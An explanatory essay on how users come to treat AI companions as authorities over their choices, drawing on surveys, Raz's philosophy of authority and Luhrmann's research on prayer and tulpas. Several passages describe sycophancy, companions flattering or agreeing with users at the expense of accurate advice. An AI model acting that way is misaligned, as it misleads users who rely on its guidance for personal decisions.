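# How people learn to treat AI companions as agents with authority over their choices

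## What it means for an AI companion to have authority

An AI companion is a chatbot with which someone has an ongoing personal relationship, using it for company, advice or talking over feelings. Some companies sell products for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, but a general assistant like ChatGPT can fill the same role, and for most users it does. People ask companions practical questions about their lives, such as whether to apologise to a sister or quit a job. Usually they treat the answer as one opinion among several and keep thinking. But sometimes they do what the companion recommended because the companion recommended it, instead of weighing the options themselves. In those cases, the companion has authority over the choice.

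Designers, researchers and regulators may want to know whether the users of a product are letting it decide for them. They can't tell from usage logs, because someone who talks to a companion for two hours a night may ignore every suggestion it makes, while someone who opens it once a month may do exactly what it recommends. Acting on someone else's advice also isn't bad in itself, since people do so with doctors and pharmacists all the time and are mostly better off. Designers, researchers and regulators therefore need a way to distinguish deference from things that resemble it, and a standard for when deference is a mistake.

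### How a companion works, and who uses one

An AI companion runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then have people compare or rate the model's replies, and train it to produce more of the kinds they rate highly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that these judgments typically come from brief, isolated exchanges, while users may talk to the finished model for months. A reply that pleases a rater in the moment could be a bad one to get every evening. Flattery is the obvious example, and researchers use the word sycophancy for an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

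A companion adds a persona, and often a memory, to the model. The persona is a steady character with a name and a manner, which developers usually create with written instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. Users also shape the persona themselves. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,000 American companion users in May 2026 and found that 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them and 19% had named it. For memory, software saves facts or passages from earlier chats and adds them to the model's input in later ones, so the model itself need not change between chats. To the user this looks like being known, and 75% of Rainie and Husser's respondents agreed that AI learns from its encounters with them.

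General assistants have also been behaving more like companions. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour that invites a bond, such as expressed emotion, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, though the exact rate is somewhat uncertain because another language model did the scoring.

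Estimates of how many people use AI this way depend heavily on what the survey asks. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that 33% had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, while 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most (68%) used general-purpose AI, and only 5% used a product designed for companionship. The respondents had joined a trial that involved talking to an AI, so the 33% figure may be too high.

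One in ten is a reasonable estimate of the share of American adults who use AI for personal advice and support. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Rainie and Husser put companion users at 27% of adult internet users, but that figure includes anyone who had used a language model to amuse themselves. According to the summary of Rainie and Husser's survey, Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 38% of companion users had asked for advice on personal matters and 20% had turned to AI when lonely. Those groups are about 10% and 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's numbers. Young people report more companion use. In a Gallup study of over 16,000 of them, 33% said they had an AI companion, according to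 the 404 Media article quoted in Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

### Five things that are easy to confuse

A hypothetical user, Ana, asks an AI companion every evening whether she should leave her job. Someone might worry that she is hooked on it, that it runs her life, or that she thinks it's a person. Any of these worries could be true while the others are false.

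| | What it is | How Ana could show it without the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived agency | How far she experiences the AI as someone with intentions and views of its own, whatever she believes on reflection | She senses that it dislikes her boss and wants her out. She finds this funny and ignores it. |
| Attachment | An emotional bond with the AI | She has grown fond of the evening chat, as people grow fond of an old car, and never takes the advice. |
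| Dependence | A continued need, which shows as distress or difficulty in functioning without the AI | She can't sleep until she has typed out her day. She barely reads the replies. |
| Deference | Letting the AI's judgement stand in place of her own, once or as a habit | She will resign on whatever day it tells her to. She thinks of it as a calculator and would happily switch to another. |
| Influence | A change in what she believes or does that the AI caused, whether or not she meant to defer | It opens every chat by asking what went wrong at work. After a month she thinks worse of the job and believes she worked this out alone. |

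Deference and influence are the hardest pair to distinguish. The companion can change Ana's mind without her feeling that she let it decide for her. She can also leave the decision entirely to the companion and get the answer she would have reached herself. An experiment that measures only people's final choices would find no effect in that case, even though she deferred.

There is evidence that people can follow a chatbot's advice without feeling a bond with it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave UK adults a single 20-minute conversation with a chatbot, and about 65% of those who discussed their careers later reported following its advice. Twenty minutes leaves little time for a bond or a habit to form. In Rainie and Husser's sample, 60% agreed that AI can think and reason, 59% found it very or moderately helpful in making personal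 decisions, and 36% felt emotionally connected to a chatbot. At least 23% of the sample therefore found AI helpful with decisions without reporting an emotional connection.

The helpfulness question can't measure deference, because Ana would call the companion helpful whether she had weighed a point it raised or simply obeyed it.

Some measures don't separate dependence (needing the AI) from deference (following it). *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 39% of American language-model users say they are growing overly dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. This is worded as dependence but mostly describes deference. Kirk and colleagues' "reliance" score combines wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice and using its information. If a design change lowered that score, it would be unclear whether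 users needed the AI less or followed it less.

### When another's word replaces one's own weighing

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers the account of authority that best fits Ana's case. In *The Problem of Authority*, he describes the problem as how to justify "subjecting one's will to that of another".

Ana has reasons to leave her job (the hours, her boss) and reasons to stay (the pay, a friend on the team). If a colleague advises her to go, that is one more reason to weigh, and a strong one if the colleague knows the industry. For Raz, by contrast, an authoritative directive gives her both a reason to do as directed and a reason not to act on the considerations that point the other way. He calls this combination a pre-emptive reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that such a reason replaces the reasons that compete with it, whereas advice has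 to outweigh them. A directive's force also comes from its source, not its content, so the opposite directive would have counted just as much.

One test is whether Ana would have stayed, on the same facts, if the companion had told her to. If so, she may be deferring. The test is most informative when her own reasons lean heavily one way and she still follows the companion, because in a close call a respected opinion can properly change the decision of someone who treats advice only as evidence. She may be deferring even after a long, thoughtful chat, since a pre-emptive reason stops her from acting on other considerations but not from discussing them. The companion's authority may also be limited to certain choices. She might let it settle the wording of a resignation letter but decide for herself whether to send it.

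Whether Ana ought to give the companion authority is a separate question from whether it has any in fact. Under Raz's normal justification thesis, she should do so only if following its directives would make her likely to do better, by the reasons that already apply to her, than working from those reasons directly. This is why it makes sense to obey a pharmacist about dosage. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out two further conditions. The directive must come from an honest attempt to weigh the subject's own reasons, and getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. Some choices fail the second condition however good the adviser is. For example, a friend might pick a better present for Ana's mother than Ana would, but it could still be better that Ana picks it.

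A companion could satisfy Raz's main thesis on some evenings. Suppose Ana's view of her job changes with how tired she is, and the companion has a record of what she wrote in calmer weeks. Following the companion's advice might then serve her better than relying on her own judgement at eleven at night. The companion would find it harder to meet the requirement to weigh Ana's own reasons, because a sycophantic reply follows what she seems to want to hear. Choosing a career is also partly choosing what sort of life to value, and Raz's concern for autonomy protects that kind of choice.

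Raz wrote in 2006 that an authority's subjects must also be able to know that it is legitimate, though Kirby argues that other parts of Raz's work point the opposite way. If the requirement stands, it is a serious obstacle to companions having legitimate authority. Ana has no record of how the companion's earlier advice on resignations turned out, and she can't judge that from its fluency.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that Raz's thesis sets too low a bar for authority. A client may do better by following a financial adviser's instructions, but the adviser has no standing to demand obedience, and a client who ignores the instructions isn't accountable to anyone for doing so. Raz replies that the power to impose a duty is distinct from a right to rule. Whoever is right about legitimate authority, observers of AI products can look for signs that users feel accountable to a companion.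 If Ana feels guilty towards the companion for staying in her job, or thinks she owes it an explanation, she is treating it as more than a good adviser.

The alternative to all this is to treat the companion as one treats most experts, as a source of evidence. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, compares the two stances for AI systems that outperform human experts, and is concerned with what to believe more than with what to do. The case for full replacement is about track records: if a system is reliably better than its user, mixing in the user's weaker judgement only drags accuracy down. Against this, Lange argues that AI systems are opaque and show little hesitation, so users may assume that the system has already taken their own considerations into account. On Lange's preferred view the output is one contributory reason among others, and the user should withhold or revisit deference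 in four circumstances:

- the question lies outside the system's validated domain
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring error
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

Otherwise the user still defers, so the two views lead to similar conclusions about something like a well-tested scan reader. They differ on Ana's question because sycophancy is a systematic bias and there is a great deal about her working life that she has never told the companion.

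### Why compare this with religion

Religious communities have long taught people to relate to a being they cannot see and to act on its guidance. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann has studied how practice makes such a being feel present and responsive. Religion is therefore useful for studying how people move from sensing a being's presence to letting its guidance settle a decision. The comparison doesn't assume that people worship chatbots. In Rainie and Husser's survey, 45% of companion users called AI just a tool, like a search engine or calculator, and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante.

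A companion answers in plain words on the first try, while a believer may have to learn what counts as an answer. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) also points out that clergy, texts and communities have mediated religious trust. A churchgoer who thinks God wants her to resign can talk to a pastor or a prayer group first. Ana may have nobody in that role, or may give the role to an AI as well. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 20% of companion users had used AI to assess whether their own AI use was healthy or dependent.

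## How religious practice teaches people to sense a presence that answers

Luhrmann's fieldwork, which she began in London in the mid-1980s, examines how invisible beings come to feel real to people. *Talking to spirits and other anthropotechnical things*, a conversation between Luhrmann and the historian of science John Tresch, discusses her finding that people had experiences of these beings and practised in order to have them. She rejects the common explanations that people who hear gods or spirits are mad, or that they simply hold a mistaken belief and a researcher only has to explain how they got their facts wrong.

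Tanya Luhrmann went to London to repeat a famous study by the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who argued that belief in witchcraft was reasonable for the Azande of central Africa. She studied educated Londoners who practised magic, and expected them to give her arguments for it. Instead they told her about power running through their bodies and gods they could feel nearby, and said she would have to practise magic herself to understand. This research became *Persuasions of the Witch's Craft* (1989). For *When God Talks Back* (2012), she spent two years in a Chicago church and two in a California church, both part of the Vineyard, a group of evangelical churches whose members expect God to talk with them. *How God Becomes Real* (2020) extends the comparison to Zoroastrians, Black Catholics, Santeria initiates and newly orthodox Jews.

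### What newcomers learn

Newcomers to the Vineyard often said they believed in God but God didn't talk to them, and they asked other members to pray for them. In a lecture on her book *When God Talks Back*, Luhrmann (2013) reports that six or nine months later they would say they recognised God's voice the way they recognised their mother's on the phone. They learned to do this in roughly six steps, although people worked on several at once.

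Church members began by giving up the idea that every thought in their heads was their own. The church taught them that thoughts could enter the mind from outside, so an image or phrase that came to them might be from God. This is hard to accept for people who grew up thinking of the mind as private, but the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology explains that cultures draw the boundary between mind and world in different places. The London magicians similarly believed that a mental image, if someone saw it clearly enough, could carry supernatural power into the ordinary world.

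Members then had to learn which thoughts to notice, since most were still their own. The church told them to look for images that popped up and stood out from their ordinary thoughts, brought a sense of peace, and seemed like something a loving God would say. They often practised by praying for someone else, with their eyes closed and a hand on the person's shoulder, while they waited for an image. A member might see a daisy, and the other person might feel that a wildflower described her perfectly. Sometimes a member saw a baby, and the other person turned out to be pregnant without having known it. According to Kirkus Reviews (1989), Luhrmann holds that London magicians, like doctors or lawyers, also learned to focus on certain kinds of evidence, in this case evidence that magic works.

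Treating God as a person in daily life was another part of the training. Luhrmann first came across the idea in San Diego, when a young woman told her that if she wanted to know God she should have a cup of coffee with him, according to Stanford Magazine. A Vineyard pastor told his congregation to do this, with a second, real cup on the table. One woman took a sandwich to a park bench and sat there with God, feeling his arm around her shoulders while they told each other about their lives. Luhrmann calls this pretending. Members mostly didn't call it that, although the Christian writer C. S. Lewis recommended the practice in a chapter called "Let's Pretend". Members took these daydreams more seriously than fiction but less seriously than the gospels.

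They also learned to picture scenes with all their senses. Luhrmann had already practised this in London for 30 minutes a day over nine months. One exercise was to imagine a journey from her home to an ideal room. Her senses came to feel more alert. One night, after some absorbing reading about the early Celts, she saw six druids outside her window, and then they vanished. She didn't think they had been physically there. Years later she found nearly the same exercise in kataphatic prayer, a form of Christian prayer in which people imagine entering a Bible scene and seeing, hearing and touching what is there. She calls such training inner sense cultivation. Vineyard members told her that their mental images grew sharper with prayer, which struck her because nobody would say that just to sound pious.

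Members held conversations in which they imagined God replying. They brought God the sort of problem that others take to a therapist, such as trouble at work or having let somebody down, and listened for the advice a therapist might give. At the end of a Sunday service, between a quarter and a third of the congregation came to the front for prayer. Other members put their hands on them and said aloud what they thought God would say, while the person being prayed for usually cried. A newcomer could therefore hear God's replies from other people before she heard them in her own head. Luhrmann thinks that each member's God was partly a combination of that person's best memories of being loved.

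Over time the replies came to feel as if they weren't entirely the person's own. In the conversation with Tresch, Luhrmann says such experiences "have a kind of authority." Someone who hears a weighty reply may still decide for herself what to do, so this isn't yet authority in Raz's sense.

A few members heard God speak out loud, in a short sentence such as "I will always be with you" from the back seat of the car. They were often so startled that they stopped the car and cried. Luhrmann argues, partly on the basis of these events, that madness doesn't explain what members experienced. People with schizophrenia often hear many voices throughout the day, and in America the voices usually say awful things. Her churchgoers reported a handful of brief events, nearly all of them good. Most members sensed a quieter presence that came and went. When they prayed and felt nothing, they said that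 God "didn't show up".

Interviews alone can't always establish what someone experienced. Luhrmann, Alderson-Day and colleagues, in *Learning to discern the voices of gods, spirits, tulpas and the dead*, warn that some evangelicals say God spoke to them, but careful follow-up questions show they are speaking figuratively. People can learn to talk like other members of their faith more easily than they can learn to hear something, and the two look similar to an observer.

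### How the being stays real alongside everyday life

The Vineyard's members said repeatedly that nothing was impossible for God, yet they never asked him to write their term papers or do their shopping. Luhrmann (2018) argues in *The Faith Frame* that they were using two ways of thinking. The faith frame consists of the memories, expectations and mental pictures that come up when someone thinks of God or the supernatural, along with the thinking and acting based on them. People use the everyday frame for ordinary things like traffic lights and kitchen tables, and it never switches off. In Luhrmann's example, a Muslim bus driver uses the everyday frame to know where to turn left, and the faith frame when he thinks that a good Muslim would wait at the stop longer than the company likes so that an elderly woman can catch the bus.

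Luhrmann compares the shift to play. A child will dry a teddy bear with a pretend towel and feed it a playdough cookie, but the child knows the cookie is playdough and is startled if an adult takes a real bite. Faith differs from play because believers also take its claims seriously as descriptions of the world.

The clearest evidence for the two frames comes from an experiment by the anthropologist Rita Astuti and the psychologist Paul Harris, which Luhrmann describes. They worked with the Vezo, a fishing people in Madagascar who say that the dead become ancestors and speak in dreams. Some participants heard about a man who died of malaria in hospital after four injections. Others heard about a man who died among his grandchildren, who later dreamed of him and built him a tomb. Astuti and Harris then asked which of the man's functions continued, such as whether his heart beat or whether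 he knew his wife's name. After both stories, people said that most functions had stopped, but those who heard about the tomb said that significantly more continued. People's answers about an invisible being may therefore depend on which frame the researcher's question brings up. The Vezo also knew when they were leaving the frame. The head of Astuti's adoptive family finished a long ritual address to the dead by joking that there wasn't going to be a reply, and everyone laughed.

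A faith frame needs content, which a paracosm can provide. Luhrmann uses that word for an imagined world that people share, with enough detail that they can keep returning to it and each find a place in it. Tolkien's Middle-earth is one, and the world of the Bible can work the same way. People can still experience the same shared details differently. In her conversation with Tresch, Luhrmann cites the classicist Sarah Iles Johnston on how ancient Greeks formed their own Apollo from the many statues they saw and stories they heard. Luhrmann thinks that more public detail makes the private version more personal and more powerful.

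Luhrmann uses the term "kindling" for the way practice and expectation make experiences of a presence come more easily over time. At the Vineyard, someone who had once identified a thought as God's began looking for more of them, and so had more chances to find one. Tresch, drawing on Luhrmann's book, notes that the first experience can be extremely intense and later ones weaker, though still enough to keep people coming back.

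The evangelicals Luhrmann studied tried to read the Bible every day, thought they should pray for at least half an hour, and said their faith would wither without such efforts. She points out that they never said anything like this about their belief that the kitchen table exists. *Notes on Tanya M. Luhrmann's book 'How God Becomes Real'* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes her suggestion that people may believe because they worship, as well as the other way round. On this view, practice takes someone from knowing in the abstract that a god exists to feeling that the god is present now and willing to respond.

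### Why an unplanned reply matters so much

Tresch says the decisive moment comes when the being does something that the person contemplating it didn't plan and can't control. Up to then, she has poured the second cup of coffee, built the scene in her head and supplied the other half of the conversation herself, so the natural explanation for any reply is that she made it up. That explanation becomes much less convincing to her when a reply surprises her, because she has no sense of having made it up.

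Other groups rely on the same cue. Luhrmann and colleagues compared charismatic evangelicals with spirit mediums, priests of traditional religion in Ghana, Westerners who drink the hallucinogen ayahuasca in Peru, and people who cultivate an imaginary companion called a tulpa. They found five marks by which these groups tend to recognise a thought that came from someone else:

- it is more sudden than ordinary thoughts
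- it feels autonomous, as if the person didn't create it
- it is stronger or louder than ordinary thoughts
- it is vivid
- it seems intended, as if someone is communicating something

In the talk *Making Invisible Friends*, Lifshitz, one of Luhrmann's co-authors, adds that suddenness, autonomy and apparent intention apply to the people with tulpas, but loudness and vividness don't. A faint reply can therefore still feel as if it came from someone else if it arrives unbidden and seems meant for the person.

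An unplanned reply is weak evidence that another mind is there. Ordinary thoughts also arrive unplanned, as when a forgotten name comes back an hour after someone stops trying to remember it. Ayahuasca drinkers make a stronger claim, saying things like "I could not have thought of that myself", and mediums look for a detail they had no way of knowing. Such a detail would be better evidence, but a group that prays together every week produces many images, and its members are likely to remember the image of a baby that turned out to be real and forget the misses.

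Tresch defends the surprise with an idea from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. Critics of religion have long said that people make an idol, forget that they made it, and then worship it. Latour replied that people can knowingly make an object and still find, when they approach it in the right way, that it acts in ways they didn't choose. Tresch compares this to a laboratory, where scientists carefully prepare instruments to produce results they didn't decide on. Luhrmann responds that people can be wrong in both cases. The important difference is how easily others can check the result. Nielsen observes that anyone with suitable equipment can detect a microbe, while a report of God's voice is much harder to repeat or verify.

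### Tulpamancy: similar techniques without a required creed

Tulpamancers deliberately create a companion in their own minds, called a tulpa, and come to experience it as a sentient being with its own personality. The word comes from Tibetan and reached the West through a 1929 book by the explorer Alexandra David-Néel. For *Varieties of Tulpa Experiences*, Veissière (2015) spent ten months studying the online forums where tulpamancers trade how-to guides. Most of the tulpamancers were in their late teens or early twenties, about three quarters were male, and many started because they were lonely.

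People who create tulpas use methods close to the Vineyard's. They concentrate on picturing the tulpa and giving it a character, and they talk to it before it exists for them, sometimes just narrating their day. This deliberate stage typically lasts up to four months, after which the tulpa seems to act without effort from its host. One student told Veissière that she was walking to class underdressed on a cold morning when her tulpa took off his coat and put it around her shoulders. She felt warmer and distinctly felt an extra layer of clothing.

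Most tulpamancers don't think anything supernatural is going on. Of the 118 Veissière asked, 76.5% explained tulpas psychologically, as mental constructs that have become sentient, and only 8.5% thought they came from outside the mind. Yet of the 73 who answered another question, 37% said their tulpa felt as real as a physical person. About half called it somewhat real, distinct from both physical people and their own thoughts. Just 4.6% found it indistinguishable from any other person, and only they saw and heard it outside their heads.

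So a person can perceive a lot of agency in a companion even when she knows that she made it and explains it by how her brain works. The figures come from small groups of volunteers on forums where members treat tulpas as persons and even discuss whether a tulpa can consent to a romance. Some answers may therefore reflect politeness within the community. Lifshitz lists guidance and help with decisions among the benefits that tulpamancers often report. This shows that people consult a being they made, but not that they obey it.

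The two practices can also coexist. In *The Inner Vehicle*, Hale (2024) argues that the Vineyard and tulpamancers use similar techniques of imagination, and examines how Christian tulpamancers tell their tulpa from God. According to Stanford Magazine, Luhrmann also recorded audio tracks like the ones she had used with Christians, but about Leland Stanford Jr., whose parents founded the university in his memory. Some undergraduates who listened said they saw him and felt that he spoke back. The magazine gives no numbers, and the results were unpublished at the time.

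### Objections to Luhrmann's account

In 2013 *HAU: Journal of Ethnographic Theory* published a symposium on Luhrmann's *When God Talks Back*. Luhrmann (2013) notes in her response, *Talking back about When God Talks Back*, that two contributors directly contradict each other on whether her findings apply outside America. Boyer (2013), in *Why "belief" is hard work*, thinks they apply everywhere. Boyer is an anthropologist known for arguing that people readily suspect hidden agents, as they do when they hear a crash in a dark house. But suspecting an agent for a moment is easier than living with one for years. Boyer points to healing ceremonies that take a whole night and 10,000 verses to cure a cold. This effort would be hard to explain if people simply took spirits for granted.

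The anthropologist Aparecida Vilaça disagrees, and told Luhrmann that American evangelicals might doubt but the Wari' of Amazonia do not. *Two or three things that I know about talking to the invisible* (Vilaça, 2013), her contribution to the symposium, describes a scene she filmed in 2003. A shaman named Orowam began talking to jaguars that no one else could see. Everyone on the jaguars' side of him ran, and parents shooed their children away. Orowam passed on the jaguars' questions, including what present Vilaça would give for filming (she offered a shirt), and after about fifteen minutes the jaguars left. As far as she could tell, nobody doubted that they had been there.

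Luhrmann replies that the scene proves her point. The community needed a trained specialist to look at the jaguars, address them aloud and report their words, because spirits aren't available to the senses in the ordinary way. Her reply is only partly convincing, because the scene shows that the Wari' need someone to tell them when a spirit has arrived, but not that they then have trouble taking the spirit seriously. If she counts both confessions of doubt and confident rituals as signs of effort, it is also hard to see what kind of religion could count against her. The scene better fits another of her proposals, that people find dangerous spirits easier to believe in than loving gods because fear is harder to dismiss than a promise of happiness. Her claim about hard work is therefore strongest for kind beings like the Vineyard's God.

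The biologist Jerry Coyne has a different objection to Luhrmann, who had written that she found it more helpful to think of faith as the questions people choose to focus on than as propositions they must hold. In *Tanya Luhrmann* (2013), on his blog Why Evolution Is True, he replies that the truth of their religion matters deeply to many believers, whatever else they get from it. Luhrmann accepts that believers make serious claims about the world, but she disputes that they hold those claims the way they hold claims about everyday objects such as tables. Her evidence is mostly about behaviour. For example, someone who prayed for the car to stop instead of braking would seem mad rather than devout.

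She also gives exceptions, such as congregations that handle poisonous snakes, Christian Scientists who refuse medical care, and the 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who killed themselves expecting to board a spaceship. She is probably right that such cases are rare. But in these cases religious guidance overrode ordinary reasons altogether, so we can't rely on the everyday frame as a safeguard.

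Fieldwork also can't separate training from selection. In *Cognitive Science, Learning, and 'Theory of Mind'*, a response published by the Religious Studies Project, the religion scholar Ann Taves breaks Luhrmann's answer into three claims: learning to hear God is difficult, it is more difficult for some people than for others, and it changes how people process information. Years of watching newcomers struggle support the first two claims. The third needs more evidence, because people who never hear God may leave the church, and those who remain would then report more experiences even if prayer had no effect. To test whether practice matters, Luhrmann randomly assigned Christian volunteers to a month of either imaginative prayer or recorded lectures on the gospels.

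## What experiments on prayer and absorption found

Vineyard members told Luhrmann that some of them were naturally better at prayer, and she suspected that temperament partly explained why some people hear God more easily than others. Luhrmann, Nusbaum and Thisted tested this in *The absorption hypothesis* (2010), Luhrmann's first quantitative study of prayer. They used a questionnaire for absorption, the tendency to become fully caught up in imagination or sensory experience.

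The questionnaire was the Tellegen Absorption Scale, which the psychologists Auke Tellegen and Gilbert Atkinson published in 1974. People mark 34 statements as true or false, and each "true" raises their score. The statements describe experiences such as getting so caught up in music that nothing else registers, still "seeing" an image after looking away from it, having smells call up colours, and sensing that someone is there before seeing them.

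Absorption scores predicted what prayer was like but had no relation to how long people prayed each day, according to the summary in *Prayer as Inner Sense Cultivation* by Luhrmann and Morgain (2012). High scorers were more likely to get images and sensations while praying, to have felt God touch them, and to experience God as a person who talked back and with whom they could laugh or get angry. Everyone in these churches hears that God is like a best friend and could have repeated it, but low scorers tended to say, often sadly, that they didn't experience God that way.

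Among people with similar absorption scores, those who prayed for longer were more likely to experience God as a person. This doesn't establish that prayer caused the experience, because people who feel that God answers them have a good reason to keep praying.

### A month of imaginative prayer

Luhrmann and Morgain dealt with that problem by randomly assigning people to a practice. They advertised in church bulletins for people interested in "spiritual transformation" and excluded anyone with a history of psychotic illness. The main analysis covers 104 volunteers, 81 of them women, with an average age of 44. Most came from four charismatic evangelical congregations near San Francisco. Two thirds of the volunteers prayed for 15 minutes a day or less, so half an hour of daily practice was a large increase.

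Each volunteer chose one of three identical envelopes. The 56 people in the prayer group received an iPod with four half-hour tracks. On each track, a speaker read a Bible passage, then reread it while inviting the listener to imagine being in the scene, using all the senses. For the 23rd psalm, for example, listeners imagined looking at the shepherd's face, feeling the breeze over the grass and following him up a hill. The speaker then paused so listeners could talk with the shepherd or with Jesus. During other pauses, they remembered a moment from their past and imagined Jesus there, comforting them.

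The 48 people in the lecture group received 24 half-hour lectures on how the gospel writers portrayed Jesus, along with a text praising the spiritual benefits of studying scripture. A third group was assigned Centering Prayer, in which people quiet the mind by returning to a single word. Luhrmann and Morgain included this group mainly to keep people who got the lectures from guessing that they were the comparison group. Only 15 people took part in Centering Prayer, and the statistics exclude them.

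Volunteers listened to recordings on iPods for 30 minutes a day, six days a week, for four weeks. The researchers checked the play counts and collected daily comment sheets. Before and after the four weeks, one interviewer asked every volunteer the same long series of questions, and the volunteers completed questionnaires and computer tasks. Kirk and colleagues' later trial of conversational AI also lasted four weeks.

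| Reported after the month | Prayer group | Lecture group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced God more like a person | 39 of 53 | 17 of 48 |
| Intense emotion associated with God | 10, plus 1 possible | 2, plus 1 possible |
| Sudden, deep sense of understanding | 8, plus 10 possible | 3, plus 7 possible |
| Meaningful unusual sensory experience | 6 | 1 |
| Fleeting false sight at the edge of vision | 8 | 9 |

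The sense of God as a person changed most. The gap between the prayer and lecture groups was 38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 56, and differences in absorption didn't account for it. The lectures also emphasized Jesus's humanity, including his pain and his friendships, so hearing about a human Jesus doesn't explain the gap. A month after the trial ended, the prayer group was still more likely to say that the practice had changed their faith and their sense of God.

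Eighteen people clearly reported that God had felt almost tangibly present during the month, and significantly more of those reports came from the prayer group. Luhrmann and Morgain counted a report only if the person described a sensation, such as something that felt like a hug.

*Lord, Teach Us to Pray* (Luhrmann, Nusbaum and Thisted, 2013) reports that the prayer group described sharper mental images and did better at spotting letters that flashed by quickly and at a task that required mental imagery. Luhrmann is more cautious about the tasks in her summary for the project's funder, which Grantome reproduces. She writes that the prayer group "possibly" used more imagery and sustained their visual attention better.

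The evidence on voices and visions is weaker still. In the same summary, Luhrmann writes of the unusual sensory experiences that "these are not strong differences". The difference between six meaningful experiences and one was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for how often people had previously had such experiences. Brief misperceptions, such as mistaking a parking meter for a person, were slightly more common in the lecture group. The trial therefore provides no evidence that prayer made people worse at recognizing what was in front of them. It may have made them more likely to have, or notice, unusual experiences that they found meaningful.

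Almost everyone in both groups said they had heard from God that month, with no difference between the groups. The groups also didn't differ in whether they said God had spoken through circumstances or had placed thoughts in their minds, which 79% of volunteers reported. The lecture group was more likely to say that God had spoken through scripture. Speaking in tongues depended mostly on the person's history, with a correlation of 0.85 between reports before and after the experiment.

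### What a community teaches about the mind

Luhrmann and Morgain's project included 13 Catholics and 34 members of the Vineyard. Everyone in both groups felt that they heard from God, but before the trial began, half of the Vineyard members and only two of the Catholics said this happened daily. Twenty-five Vineyard members and six Catholics had felt God almost tangibly present. The groups are small, but Luhrmann and Morgain reasonably take the contrast as a sign that a church's teaching about where to look for God affects how often its members experience him.

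To measure that kind of teaching, Luhrmann's team wrote questions about porosity, the idea that thoughts can cross the boundary between mind and world in either direction. Porosity is mainly a belief about how minds work, which people pick up from those around them, while absorption has more to do with how someone attends to their own experience.

Luhrmann, Weisman and colleagues tested both in *Sensing the presence of gods and spirits across cultures and faiths* (2021), a set of four studies in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. Schille-Hudson, Weisman and Luhrmann (2024) re-analysed the data in *Rates of Spiritual Presence Events*, which describes the samples. Anthropologists held in-depth interviews with 334 people of strong faith. Research assistants held shorter interviews with 1,026 adults, 260 of them charismatic evangelicals and the rest from the general population.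 Two groups of undergraduates, one of 519 and one of 505, filled in paper surveys.

The researchers measured porosity in two ways. First, they told people short stories about strong feelings and asked what could follow, such as whether a woman might fall ill because her neighbour was angry with her. They also asked how likely it was that, for example, spirits can read people's thoughts and act on them. To measure the outcome, they gave people a list of experiences, such as hearing a spirit speak aloud or feeling God's touch, and asked whether they had ever had each one. In the in-depth interviews, they also asked whether the person had heard a voice with their ears and turned to see where it came from.

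People who scored higher on porosity reported more of these experiences, as did people who scored higher on absorption, both within and between countries. *These two factors are linked to the experience of otherworldly phenomena* (Reynolds, 2021) reports that in the last study, the same two measures also predicted experiences with no religious content, like hearing a phone ring when it hadn't. Stanford News (2021) reports that people in more secular settings, such as the United States and urban China, had fewer spiritual experiences, and that evangelicals in every country had more of them than followers of the other local traditions studied, which ranged from Buddhism to other kinds of Christianity.

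The most common experiences were the least strange. Schille-Hudson and colleagues found that 66% of people had felt overwhelming emotion in prayer and 59% had received a thought from God or a spirit, with the latter ranging from 84% in Vanuatu to 35% in China. Only 18% had ever smelled a god or spirit. In all five countries, people were more likely to have sensed that a being was nearby than to have seen, heard or touched one. Much of what people report as contact with a spirit is therefore an ordinary thought, dream or feeling that they attribute to someone else.

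### The 2025 replication

Weisman and Luhrmann (2025), in *Shifting Between Models of Mind*, repeated the last of the 2021 studies with 1,779 American adults recruited through the survey site Prolific. They registered their predictions in advance. About 43% of the sample were Christian and 39% had no religion, so these weren't people who had volunteered for a study of prayer.

Porosity and absorption both predicted spiritual experiences again. Someone one standard deviation above average on the Porosity Scale scored about 0.61 standard deviations above average on spiritual experiences. The figure was 0.50 for the porosity stories and 0.35 for absorption. When Weisman and Luhrmann put porosity and absorption in the same model, porosity remained a strong predictor, but the figure for absorption fell to between 0.13 and 0.20. Absorption remained a stronger predictor of hallucination-like and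 paranormal experiences than of spiritual ones, at about 0.31.

The survey also supports the idea that people learn porosity from a community. Religious affiliation accounted for 21–22% of the variation in Porosity Scale scores but only 4–5% of the variation in absorption. Most participants, however, saw the mind as partly open. Across the two porosity measures, 22% rejected every item and 2% accepted every one. Even among those without a religion, 59% accepted at least one item, if only as something that might happen.

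From this, Weisman and Luhrmann explain how the two factors work together. In everyday life, they argue, nearly everyone treats thoughts as private and as their own. Most people can also think in a more porous way at certain moments, such as when a dream seems to come true. Absorption helps them shift to this way of thinking in two ways. People who can stop checking for a while whether an experience is real can stay in the porous way of thinking, and people with vivid inner images find that what they imagine there feels more real.

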